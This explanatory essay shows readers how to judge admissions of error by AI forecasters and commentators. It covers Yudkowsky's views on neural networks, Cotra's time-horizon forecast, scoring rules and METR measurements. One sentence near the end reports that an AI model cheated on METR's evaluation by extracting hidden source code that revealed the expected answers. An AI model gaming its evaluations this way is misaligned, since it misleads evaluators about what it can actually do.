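# How to judge public admissions of error by commentators on AI capabilities and AI risk

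## What counts as admitting an error, and why non-experts look for it

An error admission is a source's public statement that something it earlier said, predicted or did was mistaken. Writers on AI and its risks have made many, partly because the technology has developed in ways few people foresaw and partly because some of these writers had published their predictions. Readers without technical training often use these admissions to decide whom to trust. Whether they are right to do so depends on exactly what the source conceded.

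Two reactions to AI progress in 2026 differ in how much a reader can check. In January, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's middle estimate was that by the end of the year AI agents would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. Within weeks a new model reached roughly 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she restated her number, called her forecasts "much too conservative" and offered a new guess of over 100 hours. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Days earlier, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus had been 2035. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, quotes a social media user's response that perhaps "the problem was easier than expected". That may be true,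 but a reader can't check it because it doesn't identify a forecast, who made it or how far off it was.

### What the claims are about

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the view, now common among people who work on AI safety, that within a few years AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI, that systems far more capable than any human will quickly follow, and that the world will change radically soon after. Williams thinks it would be wrong to dismiss this view as the talk of charlatans, since AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously.

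Arguments about such views often involve a few technical terms. In *symbolic AI*, programmers write rules and meanings into the machine by hand. A *neural network* consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts those strengths until its outputs improve. *Deep learning* means using neural networks with many layers. A *language model* is a large neural network that learns to handle language by predicting the next word in very large amounts of text.

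In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), the writer Robert Wright recalls assuming in 1983, as most people in AI did, that a human would have to explain the meanings of words to a machine before it could use them skilfully. Language models start with nothing like a dictionary, and nobody ever gives them one. Wright says he had it "exactly backwards". Natural language processing, the field that tries to make human language tractable for computers, dates from the 1940s and helped invent language models, but Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that their rise surprised many of the field's own researchers.

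*AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people, or as top experts, across nearly all mental work; authors set the threshold at different levels. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. For example, according to *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, currently expects an "intelligence explosion" (machines designing ever better machines) to start in 2027. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks for measuring and comparing AI systems. METR, the evaluation organisation where Cotra works, uses one to estimate the quantity in her forecast, which it calls the *time horizon*.

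A single year in a headline can be a *median*, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of the event, or a *mode*, the single most likely date. The two can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in 2030, and spreads the other half thinly over later years. Her mode is 2027 and her median is the end of 2030. If 2027 passes without AGI, a newspaper may report that her prediction failed, although she had given that outcome an 80% chance. Estimates that pool many people's guesses can also be out of date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many people on forecasting sites do not keep their numbers current, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though not nearly as early as 2026.

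### Judging people when the claims are out of reach

A reader who cannot assess a training method or a forecasting model has to assess the people who vouch for it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a layperson, while remaining one, can have good reason to believe one expert over a rival. He lists five possible sources of evidence:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
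2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their past track records.

All of them have drawbacks. Many of the premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether they are true. The outsider can still notice when one side answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman counts this as a modest sign of greater expertise, but warns that smooth debaters can fake it. Another expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert would be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If a hundred slavish followers agree with their guru, their agreement adds no weight to the guru's opinion. AI forecasters read and influence one another constantly, so ten similar timelines may be worth much less than ten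 independent opinions. On interests, Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a statement that only experts can assess today may become one that anybody can check later. His example is an eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether the prediction was right, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. People can check AI forecasts in the same way if they have a date and a clear outcome. Goldman adds that a correct yes-or-no answer may be luck, whereas picking the one effective medicine out of tens of thousands is very unlikely to be. By that reasoning, a forecaster who names a figure gives the public far more to judge than one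 who says that AI will keep improving.

Admitting error is not on Goldman's list, but it helps non-experts mainly by informing them about track records. Goldman concedes that novices only occasionally know these, and a source that publishes its own misses spares the reader a long search. An admission also has some bearing on interests, because most people would rather hide a miss and disclosing one usually puts them at a disadvantage. That disadvantage can disappear if audiences reward humility, since commentators can then profit from humble phrasing. Goldman notes a warning from the legal scholar Scott Brewer that an expert's demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for demeanour.

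Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more hopeful than Goldman. She holds that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge scientific testimony by assessing the expertise, honesty and epistemic responsibility of the person who gives it. She ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists outside the field, up to those who lead it. Honesty is in doubt where there are conflicts of interest, past plagiarism or faked data, cherry-picked statistics, or persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Epistemic responsibility means answering to other inquirers for what one claims. Anderson calls someone dogmatic if they persist in a claim while ignoring counterevidence from competent critics, and there is no reason to think that a dogmatist's beliefs rest on a rational assessment of the evidence. The layperson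 should also ask whether the trustworthy experts agree.

Responsiveness is the part that bears on admissions, and Anderson shows how an outsider can observe it. In her example, someone who denies evolution asserts that no transitional fossils exist. A palaeontologist describes the series that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the original claim. Even someone who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier hasn't responded to the evidence, which Anderson calls "dialogic irrationality". If the denier had objected that two of the fossils were reptiles, the objection would have been false, but it would have been a reply.

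Her criteria don't include whether an expert admits mistakes. An expert can respond to criticism by conceding a refuted point or by rebutting the critic, so one who has admitted few errors may still have met every objection properly. She also doesn't treat error as disqualifying, and says laypeople should accept a settled consensus despite a few errors by the scientists who share it. She recommends Wikipedia as a starting point, partly for its self-correcting measures.

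Her scheme only partly fits AI forecasting. Her test case is climate change, where a survey of the research literature found that 75% of papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming and none rejected it. The literature on AI timelines is not as settled, and she advises suspending judgement where experts have not converged. Much of the debate also takes place on blogs, so her rule against publicising ideas before peers have reviewed them would count against careful and careless authors alike. Detecting faked data also takes more than a high-school education. An outsider can still watch how a commentator behaves when the facts contradict their claims.

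### The forms an admission takes

Admissions of error range from withdrawing a paper to saying half a sentence on a podcast, and the form largely determines how much an outsider can verify.

| Form | What it is | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Formal retraction | The author or publisher withdraws a published work | Which work no longer stands and, usually, why |
| Dated correction | A note attached to the original text | The old wording against the new, and how long the error stood |
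| Mistakes page | A standing public list of the source's own errors | Whether the source keeps it up, and whether known serious errors appear on it |
| Retrospective | A later review that compares claims with events | Each claim against its outcome, if the review quotes the original |
| Revised model | A new version of a calculation or forecast | Which inputs changed and how far the answer moved |
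| Settled bet | A payment on terms that both sides fixed in advance | The terms, the deadline and the payment |
| Aside in an interview | A passing remark | Often only that the person said it |

Retrospectives are common in this field and vary a good deal. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) returns to an article he published in March 2025 and links to an archived copy, so readers can compare the two. His main claim, that four drivers of AI progress would keep working through 2028, has held so far, but he underestimated what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* is an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The interviewer says early on that they will also discuss what did not happen, which makes the misses harder to skip. Even a thorough review may grade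 only what is easy to count. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* contrasts the rigorous grading of numerical forecasts, on benchmarks and revenue, with the treatment of the qualitative ones.

A retrospective written by an outsider is not an admission, but it helps readers see what a source has left unsaid. In a November 2024 talk, Ed Zitron, a widely cited AI sceptic, called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* compares that claim with Meta's revenue, which rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025. Zitron also called Meta "a dying product", and revenue is a weaker test of that claim.

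### Wrong, unlucky, persuaded or dishonest

A forecaster is wrong, as the term is used here, when the facts or reasoning were faulty given what people could have known at the time. A sound forecast can still miss. Cotra put her 20th percentile at 15 hours and her 80th at 40, which leaves a 40% chance of a result outside that range, so one such result would not prove that she had reasoned badly. Repeated surprises in the same direction are harder to put down to chance. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives an example from software engineering. Two new models had beaten the author's expectations, which was little reason to change a view because some models are bound to make large jumps, but the next model then beat expectations as well.

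Commentators sometimes excuse an error by saying that nobody could have predicted the outcome. In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, Yu (2026) discusses novelists who failed to foresee how AI would develop and writes that "much of this was unpredictable". But Yu then scores the stories feature by feature, so readers can see which authors came close. A pundit who offers only the excuse is making a factual claim, and one person who did predict the outcome is enough to refute it.

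Changing one's mind on new evidence need not involve an error, because the earlier view may have been reasonable at the time. Readers can examine the reasons for the change. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes analysts who came to expect slower progress after learning that more than two-thirds of the improvement in "reasoning" models came from giving them longer to think, a gain that nobody could repeat without many more chips. Their reason was specific and open to challenge, even though, by Todd's count, most forecasts of the past 18 months predicted slower progress than occurred.

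Sometimes people dispute whether there was an error to admit. Häggström recalls that in September 2024 an OpenAI employee spoke of the Riemann hypothesis as something AI might aim to solve, and the AI critic Gary Marcus rebuked the employee for "misleading" people. After the proof appeared, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it had needed extensive guidance from Alpöge and that current AI could not have managed it alone. He can say his 2024 complaint stands if it was about AI working unaided, but he has something to retract if it was about AI solving the problem at all. Readers can tell which he meant only from the original wording.

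Anderson classes plagiarism and faked data under honesty. Someone who confesses to such misconduct gives readers reason to doubt everything else he has reported, whereas a bad forecast mostly discredits the method behind it. An ordinary admission of error is evidence of candour, the tendency to admit errors once one has made them. It doesn't show how often the person errs, since a careless forecaster may be very candid.

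### The questions to ask

A reader can put the same questions to any admission, and the order matters because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. What did the source originally claim, in what words and on what date?
2. How large was the miss, and in which direction?
3. Which part of the reasoning failed?
4. Did the source's main conclusion depend on that part? If so, the admission is a *load-bearing concession*, and the conclusion or its stated probability should move. If the admission sounds candid but costs the source nothing, and leaves its conclusions and methods untouched, it is a *cosmetic concession*.
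5. What prompted the admission: the source's own checking, a critic, a lost bet, or a result too public to deny?
6. What has the source done differently since?
7. How far should all this raise or lower trust in the source's other claims?

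## Finding the original claim: early AI risk theorists and neural networks

When people admit an error, their description of it rarely matches what they originally said. It usually comes years later, is shorter, and uses newer vocabulary. A careful reader therefore starts by finding the original words and their date.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a useful practice case. He has written about the dangers of AI since around 2000 and co-founded a research institute devoted to them. In 2023 he said on a podcast that he had been wrong about how capable one kind of neural network would become. His critics and defenders still disagree about what he used to believe, partly because many of them rely on paraphrases or memory.

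### What Yudkowsky wrote in 2008

In 2008 Yudkowsky published a blog post called *Logical or Connectionist AI?* ("connectionist" is an older word for neural-network approaches). Critics usually quote a passage where he complains that neural networks have spent 30 years "failing" to produce real AI while people go on marketing them as a revolution. His complaint was mostly about the marketing, though the passage reads like a dismissal of neural networks on its own. He put quotation marks around "failing", explained that he meant "not yet succeeding", and added that he drew no particular conclusion from this.

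He was harsher about the rival approach, symbolic AI, often nicknamed GOFAI for "good old-fashioned AI". He thought such systems would not produce general intelligence "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon". He also praised a robot that ran on a network of about twenty artificial neurons, because its builders had studied the biology closely and had a name and an equation for every neuron. He wanted the makers of an AI to understand why its design worked.

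Other remarks from the period are more critical of neural networks. In a comment under the same post he wrote, "I'm no fan of neurons". He was replying to a commenter using the name Marvin Minsky who defended *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of early neural networks, so the remark was partly a response to a particular argument. But he added that his view might be clearer from his other posts, which suggests a general attitude. In those posts he mocked people who expected intelligence to emerge from a network just because it was large and interconnected. He also wrote that a standard trained network resembles a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. Someone who foresaw the success of deep learning seems unlikely to have written this.

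In a longer paper from 2008, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky raised a different objection, that neural networks are opaque. He wrote that the user cannot see how the network reaches its decisions and that this is hard to change. His "nightmare scenario" was that mature, powerful, public techniques could be combined into a dangerous AI, but nobody could use them to build a safe one without redoing decades of work. Neural networks were one of his two examples of such techniques. The worry makes little sense unless he thought they might contribute to a working AI.

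### Go, GPT-3 and the 2023 admission

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that used deep learning, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. People who were following Yudkowsky at the time remember that he was surprised, but their accounts are second-hand. His own words are better evidence. They come from a written conversation he had with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in late 2021, which the two published as a transcript.

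Yudkowsky had long argued that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds, so an improving AI would cross it very quickly. In the transcript he says the gap is a little broader than he used to think, because the Go programs took a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best. This is a small concession about speed and has nothing to do with whether neural networks work.

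Ngo also asked about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Yudkowsky called it some evidence for the outlook of Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, who had made "something like an advance prediction" about it. But GPT-3 did not convince Yudkowsky that developers could get human-level performance just by enlarging the same design to 300 trillion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths) and training it on 10 trillion samples. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 1,700 times fewer. He said he had other ideas about how to reach AGI, and called the scaling approach "Stack More Layers".

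Yudkowsky made the admission in 2023 on Lex Fridman's podcast. He recalled telling people that stacking more layers of transformers, the neural network design behind modern language models, would not get all the way to AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, had gone further than he expected that approach to go, and he said that at such moments one should say "oops". When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, Yudkowsky said yes.

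Yudkowsky can't have been retracting a claim from 2008, because the transformer dates from 2017. The closest dated original is his 2021 answer to Ngo. He was also conceding less than it may seem. GPT-4 showed that he had underestimated how far the approach would go, but it was not AGI, so it left open whether the approach would get there. Still, his view had clearly changed. In a TED talk the same year, he guessed that AI smarter than humanity would arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers", and zero would mean that the existing approach was enough.

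Others have since described the admission as broader than it was. One commenter on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, wrote that Yudkowsky "did think neural nets wouldn't work" and had explicitly told Fridman so. When the writer Gwern Branwen asked for the quotation, the commenter found and added it, and it was about transformers and AGI. In Asterisk, the reviewer Clara Collier credited Yudkowsky with admitting that his years of scepticism about neural networks were a mistake, which is also more than he said in the exchange with Fridman.

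### Three readings of the old view

People who argue about Yudkowsky's record tend to attribute one of three beliefs to him, and the 2023 statement is an admission of something different depending on which belief he held.

| What he may have believed in 2008 | What he would then have been conceding in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Neural networks cannot produce AGI | That he had probably misjudged the whole approach, although GPT-4 had not yet proved it |
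| Neural networks will not produce AGI soon | That his timing was off |
| Neural networks might produce AGI, but it would be unsafe | Nothing, since GPT-4's abilities do not show that anyone can make such systems safe |

Branwen defends a mixture of the last two. He says Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks can work and always objected mainly that they are black boxes. In Branwen's view, Yudkowsky's mistake, which he has admitted, was about timing. Branwen says he made the same mistake, as did nearly everyone on LessWrong who had looked at the subject. He says that neural networks in 2008 were astonishingly unimpressive, and that even Jürgen Schmidhuber, who promoted his laboratory's networks as hard as anyone, had little to show beyond winning contests in reading handwritten digits.

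Jacob Cannell, who had backed neural networks for years, thinks this lets Yudkowsky off too lightly. He argues that it doesn't help much to say Yudkowsky merely thought other approaches would be safer, "if no other paradigms ever had a chance". Recommending an approach as safer implies that it could work. Cannell says his own view changed between about 2010 and 2014, when he realised that the standard method of training networks, with a few simple tricks, was a far more general learning method than people had assumed. He accuses the LessWrong community of taking its beliefs about AI from Yudkowsky's old essays instead of reading the research. Branwen similarly says he noticed the change before Yudkowsky did because he was following the deep learning literature much more closely.

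The claim that Yudkowsky thought neural networks could never work has the least support of the three in the written record. He doesn't say so in any of the passages that critics quote, and the nightmare scenario is evidence against it. He plainly did think neural networks were unsafe. He also seems to have expected little from them in the near future, but he gave no date, so we can't measure how wrong he was. Cannell's point still holds. In a separate argument about the same posts, one of Yudkowsky's defenders eventually granted that the posts are evidence against his judgement of which research would succeed, though not of which would be safe. This doesn't settle whether the mistake weakens his case that AI is dangerous.

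### A critic corrects her own memory

Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of near-term AGI forecasts, has shown how to test a reputation against dated documents. In December 2025, she used *Yarrow's Quick takes* (2023), a running page on the Effective Altruism Forum, to examine the belief that the LessWrong community saw Covid-19 coming before other people did. The New York Times had reported on 2 February 2020 that many experts expected a pandemic, and the US Centers for Disease Control warned Americans on 25 February that disruption might be severe. LessWrong's most prominent call to prepare appeared on 28 February. Bouchard concluded that the belief was a myth. Some readers disagreed, and one pointed to worried posts from late January on the Effective Altruism Forum, a neighbouring community. She replied that any large group would contain a few such examples. They did not reach agreement, but anyone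 could open the documents they were disagreeing about.

Bouchard relied on memory for a claim about Yudkowsky. In the comments on a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), the institute he co-founded, she wrote that around 2015 or 2016 he was still saying that symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to AGI. Another commenter called this "made up" and quoted the line about a computer the size of the moon. Bouchard insisted that she had seen him make the claim about symbolic AI in a Facebook group, and suggested that he might have changed his mind after 2008 or distinguished symbolic AI from GOFAI. Someone asked her to find the post, since it would count against his record if he had written it. Elsewhere on the forum she told the same story but dated the exchange "in or around 2017".

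On 18 January 2026 she added a notice to each of these comments. She had found the old Facebook comments and saw that she had misremembered important details of her exchanges, around 2016 to 2018, with Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, also at the institute. She told readers to treat her recollections as "unreliable memory". She crossed out the passage in one comment and linked each notice to a further comment setting out what she found.

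Most of this is good practice. She did the search herself, left the old text visible, dated the notice to the minute and put it on several comments. The notice doesn't specify which details were wrong, so a reader has to follow the link to learn how much of the story still holds. Until then, her original comments aren't good grounds for saying that Yudkowsky favoured symbolic AI in 2016, and her correction doesn't establish that he expected deep learning to succeed. She had also complained that he never properly explained when and why his view of deep learning changed. That complaint doesn't rest on the Facebook exchange, and a reader can check it against what he has published.

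### Other early theorists

Yudkowsky's views from the 1990s are easier to establish. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel discusses Yudkowsky's prediction that transformative nanotechnology would probably appear suddenly, "no later than 2010", and would by default cause human extinction. Yudkowsky was making this prediction until at least 1999, when he was about 20, and the deadline passed without it coming true. In a series of essays in 2008, including *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he rejected another belief from his youth, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and do it, so people should build one as soon as possible. He had argued for this in public, and the essays describe his former reasoning at length, so readers can check what he was retracting by comparing his original arguments with his later account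 of them.

Critiques of the original claims also need to be checked for later corrections. Garfinkel wrote in his critique that there was something like a 50% chance he would want to correct part of it. In later notes on the same post, he listed changes he would make, including adding caveats to an example about Yudkowsky's use of "coherence arguments", or dropping it, because commenters had shown him a more charitable interpretation. Anyone who quotes the critique without those notes is quoting a version that Garfinkel no longer fully endorses.

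Branwen calls Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, the one exception to the general failure to foresee how well deep learning would do and when. At the end of 2011, Legg wrote on his blog that he had not changed his forecast for human-level AI, which had a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. Branwen adds that Legg was right partly for the wrong reasons. About half of Legg's confidence came from the growth of computing power, which did matter, and the other half came from enthusiasm about discoveries in neuroscience, which contributed very little to modern AI systems. A reader who saw only the dates would give Legg too much credit for his reasoning.

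The wording of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim about Go matters more than the date it implied. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he observed that Go programs had been getting steadily stronger and wrote that, if they kept improving at that rate, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later. Bostrom had described what might happen if the trend continued, and progress then sped up, so it would be misleading to say that he predicted 2024 and missed by eight years. An admission from him would properly be about trusting the trend, if he did trust it.

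### How to trace a claim

Finding the original claim starts with the earliest copy of the text. Web archives such as the Wayback Machine keep dated copies of pages, and many forums show when an author last edited a post. Comparing an old copy with the current one helps, because either can mislead on its own. One archived copy of the MIRI fundraising thread predates Bouchard's notice, so someone who found only that copy would think she still makes the claim in her Facebook story. The current copy can mislead when an author has quietly improved an old prediction and only the archive has the version that failed.

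The next step is to read the sentences on either side of the quotation and the comment or question that the author was answering. "I'm no fan of neurons" and the complaint about 30 years of failure both read differently in context. It also helps to check that the words in the admission existed when the original claim was supposedly made. If a person now says they were wrong about "transformers" or "scaling", the claim they mean is probably more recent than their critics suppose.

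Sometimes the search takes only a minute. During his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky tried to remember whether a journal or conference had ever accepted a machine-written paper. He vaguely recalled that people had written the successful hoaxes by hand. Then he found a 2015 news story about three MIT students whose program had written an accepted paper, and typed "oh, wait, I'm wrong!" Nothing important depended on the point, so he had little to lose by admitting the error, but the example shows how easily a confident person can misremember.

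*Hindsight bias* also distorts memory. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think that it was more predictable than it was and that they had expected it. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's upcoming visits to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, the students tended to remember giving higher chances than they had to outcomes they believed had happened.

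The bias affects people who judge forecasters as much as the forecasters themselves. One reader answered Branwen's account of how poor neural networks looked in 2008 by pointing to a 2007 Google lecture by the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton showed a network that learned to read handwriting mostly from unlabelled examples, and the reader thought it had felt like the first real leap in decades. Perhaps it was, but people who watch the lecture now know what came of it. It is fairer to look at what other informed people were writing in the same year. If almost all of them also missed the promise of neural networks, the error is weaker evidence of one person's poor judgment, though he still can't claim special foresight.

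Often no record of the original claim survives, or none ever existed. Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether, between about 2008 and 2015, he had made any advance predictions of what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky answered "not especially that come to mind", and said that, given his view of the future, he shouldn't expect to know this kind of thing. Some of his defenders would penalize people only for wrong predictions, not for missing ones. One of them has also suggested that if Yudkowsky had seen the potential of neural networks early, he would probably have kept quiet to avoid encouraging a dangerous technology.

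A critic replied that a forecaster can make a prediction in secret and still get credit for it by publishing a *hash*, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the text of the prediction. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the text, but once the forecaster releases the text, anyone can repeat the calculation and see that it matches. The critic argued that if a reader would think better of a forecaster who published a hash, the reader should think slightly worse of one who never does. For example, if a reader gives a 20% chance that a writer privately foresaw some development, and thinks that half of the writers who foresaw it would have left proof, then searching and finding no proof lowers the chance to about 11%. The size of this modest drop depends on how likely a writer who was right would have been to leave proof. Even people who were right would seldom have kept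 a copy of an offhand remark in an old Facebook group, so failing to find one should hardly change the reader's estimate.

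## Measuring how wrong a forecast was: retrospectives on AI benchmark predictions

Once a reader has the original claim, they can work out how far it was from what happened. This is simple if the forecaster named a single number, but takes more care if they gave probabilities, because events to which a good forecaster gives a 20% chance should still happen about one time in five. Benchmarks are well suited to this because they produce scores on known dates, and many people have publicly predicted those scores.

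### Scoring a probability

Forecasters who predict a quantity often state percentiles. A 20th percentile of 15 hours means they give a 20% chance of a result below 15 hours. The reader then checks where the result fell. A result between the 20th and 80th percentiles is unremarkable. A result above the 80th should occur one time in five, and a result above the 99th one time in a hundred.

For yes-or-no questions, forecasters mostly use two scores. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

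Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The *logarithmic score* uses only q, the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −ln(q)

Lower logarithmic scores are also better, and always answering 50% gives 0.69. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how heavily they penalize overconfidence. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance has a Brier score of 0.81, and one who gave it 1% has 0.98, which is not much worse. Their logarithmic scores are 2.3 and 4.6, and a forecaster who gave the event no chance gets an infinite penalty. With either score, forecasters do best on average by stating the probabilities they believe.

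A survey by the AI Digest collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people. Three questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that helped analyse the survey, the median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, and the average logarithmic score is 0.72. Both averages are slightly worse than a forecast of 50% on every question would have scored, though three questions are too few to support much of a conclusion.

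### One miss and several

If a forecaster's medians are sound, each result has an even chance of landing above its median, so five independent results would all exceed their medians about 3% of the time. A reader who saw this would have good reason to suspect a bias.

AI questions are rarely independent, though. One strong new model can raise the top scores in coding, mathematics and security in the same week. As a rough correction, statisticians treat n questions whose results have an average correlation of r as about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Five questions with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7, so five misses in the same direction are only slightly stronger evidence than one or two.

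### Cotra's forecast of the software time horizon

On 14 January, Cotra published a forecast in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, of the longest time horizon that METR would report by 31 December. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours.

Most of the forecast came from a trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up since 2024. If the horizon starts at five hours and doubles every d months, it will be 5 × 2^(12/d) hours a year later. In her March review, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra calculated this for three doubling times. She also noticed that she should have counted from 24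 November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out, and the last column uses that date.

| Doubling time | Period it describes | Horizon at the end of 2026, counting from January | Counting from 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019 to 2025 | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| About 4 months | Since 2024 | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 3.5 months | 2025 alone | 54 hours | 68 hours |

In January she had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and had added a little in case growth was speeding up. She had taken the four-month doubling time seriously but hadn't calculated the forecast it implied, which was already above her 80th percentile. The information she needed was available in January, so the error was more than bad luck. She says in the review that her median and especially her 80th percentile should have been higher from the start.

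Her revised guess of over 100 hours is a new forecast, and a reader can see how big a change it is by fitting a curve to her January range. A *log-normal* curve is a bell curve on a scale where equal steps multiply the hours instead of adding to them, which suits something that grows by doubling. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The natural logarithm of 40/15 is 0.98. On any bell curve the 20th and 80th percentiles are 1.68 standard deviations apart, so one standard deviation is 0.98/1.68, or 0.58.
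2. The natural logarithm of 100/24 is 1.43, which puts 100 hours 2.45 standard deviations above her median.
3. Only about 0.7% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

In January, she was in effect giving less than a 1% chance to something that by March she thought more likely than not. The exact figure depends on the shape of her probability distribution, and she may have meant to give high values more probability. In her January post, she described the 80th percentile as too long for METR to bound accurately, and "probably around 40 hours" in reality.

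The gap looks smaller when measured in months of progress. Going from 24 hours to 100 takes about two doublings, which is seven months at the 2025 rate and 14 months at the long-run rate. If the horizon was 12 hours in early February and doubles every 3.5 months, it reaches about 100 hours, the new figure, at the end of December. Cotra had mostly switched from the seven-year trend to the one-year trend and started from a newer model.

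### How solid the February measurement was

That newer model was Claude Opus 4.6. METR first estimated its horizon at about 14.5 hours, then on 3 March corrected a mistake in its statistical modelling, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. Cotra's review came out two days later and used the lower number, so the correction doesn't undermine her admission. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she says she doesn't take the figure literally.

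METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some tasks have only a few successful human attempts and others have none. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less stable. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, so a measured horizon of 12 hours could mean anything from 5 to 28 hours.

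The individual tasks gave Cotra firmer evidence. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that METR judged would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in about six tries, and four every time. But METR had timed people on only five of the 19 and estimated the times for the rest.

Since then, measuring has become harder. METR has warned since May on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. Cotra's January median and her new guess are both above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, although the results were consistent with progress roughly on trend. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later that month, the result depended heavily on how the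 evaluators treated runs in which the model had cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR's latest measurements appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The deadline for Cotra's forecast is 31 December. Settling it will require finding the longest horizon METR has reported by then and checking which set of tasks it comes from, because a new set can shift every model's score. Her revised guess will be harder to grade than her original forecast because it has no percentiles and she made it conditional on anyone being able to measure horizons that long.

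### Whether the scale means what it seems to

Counting a miss in doublings assumes that each doubling is about equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that this isn't always true. It uses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time a person needs to complete it. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly evenly with each doubling, so doublings are a reasonable unit for Cotra's miss. But a growth rate that comes partly from the easy range may not last.

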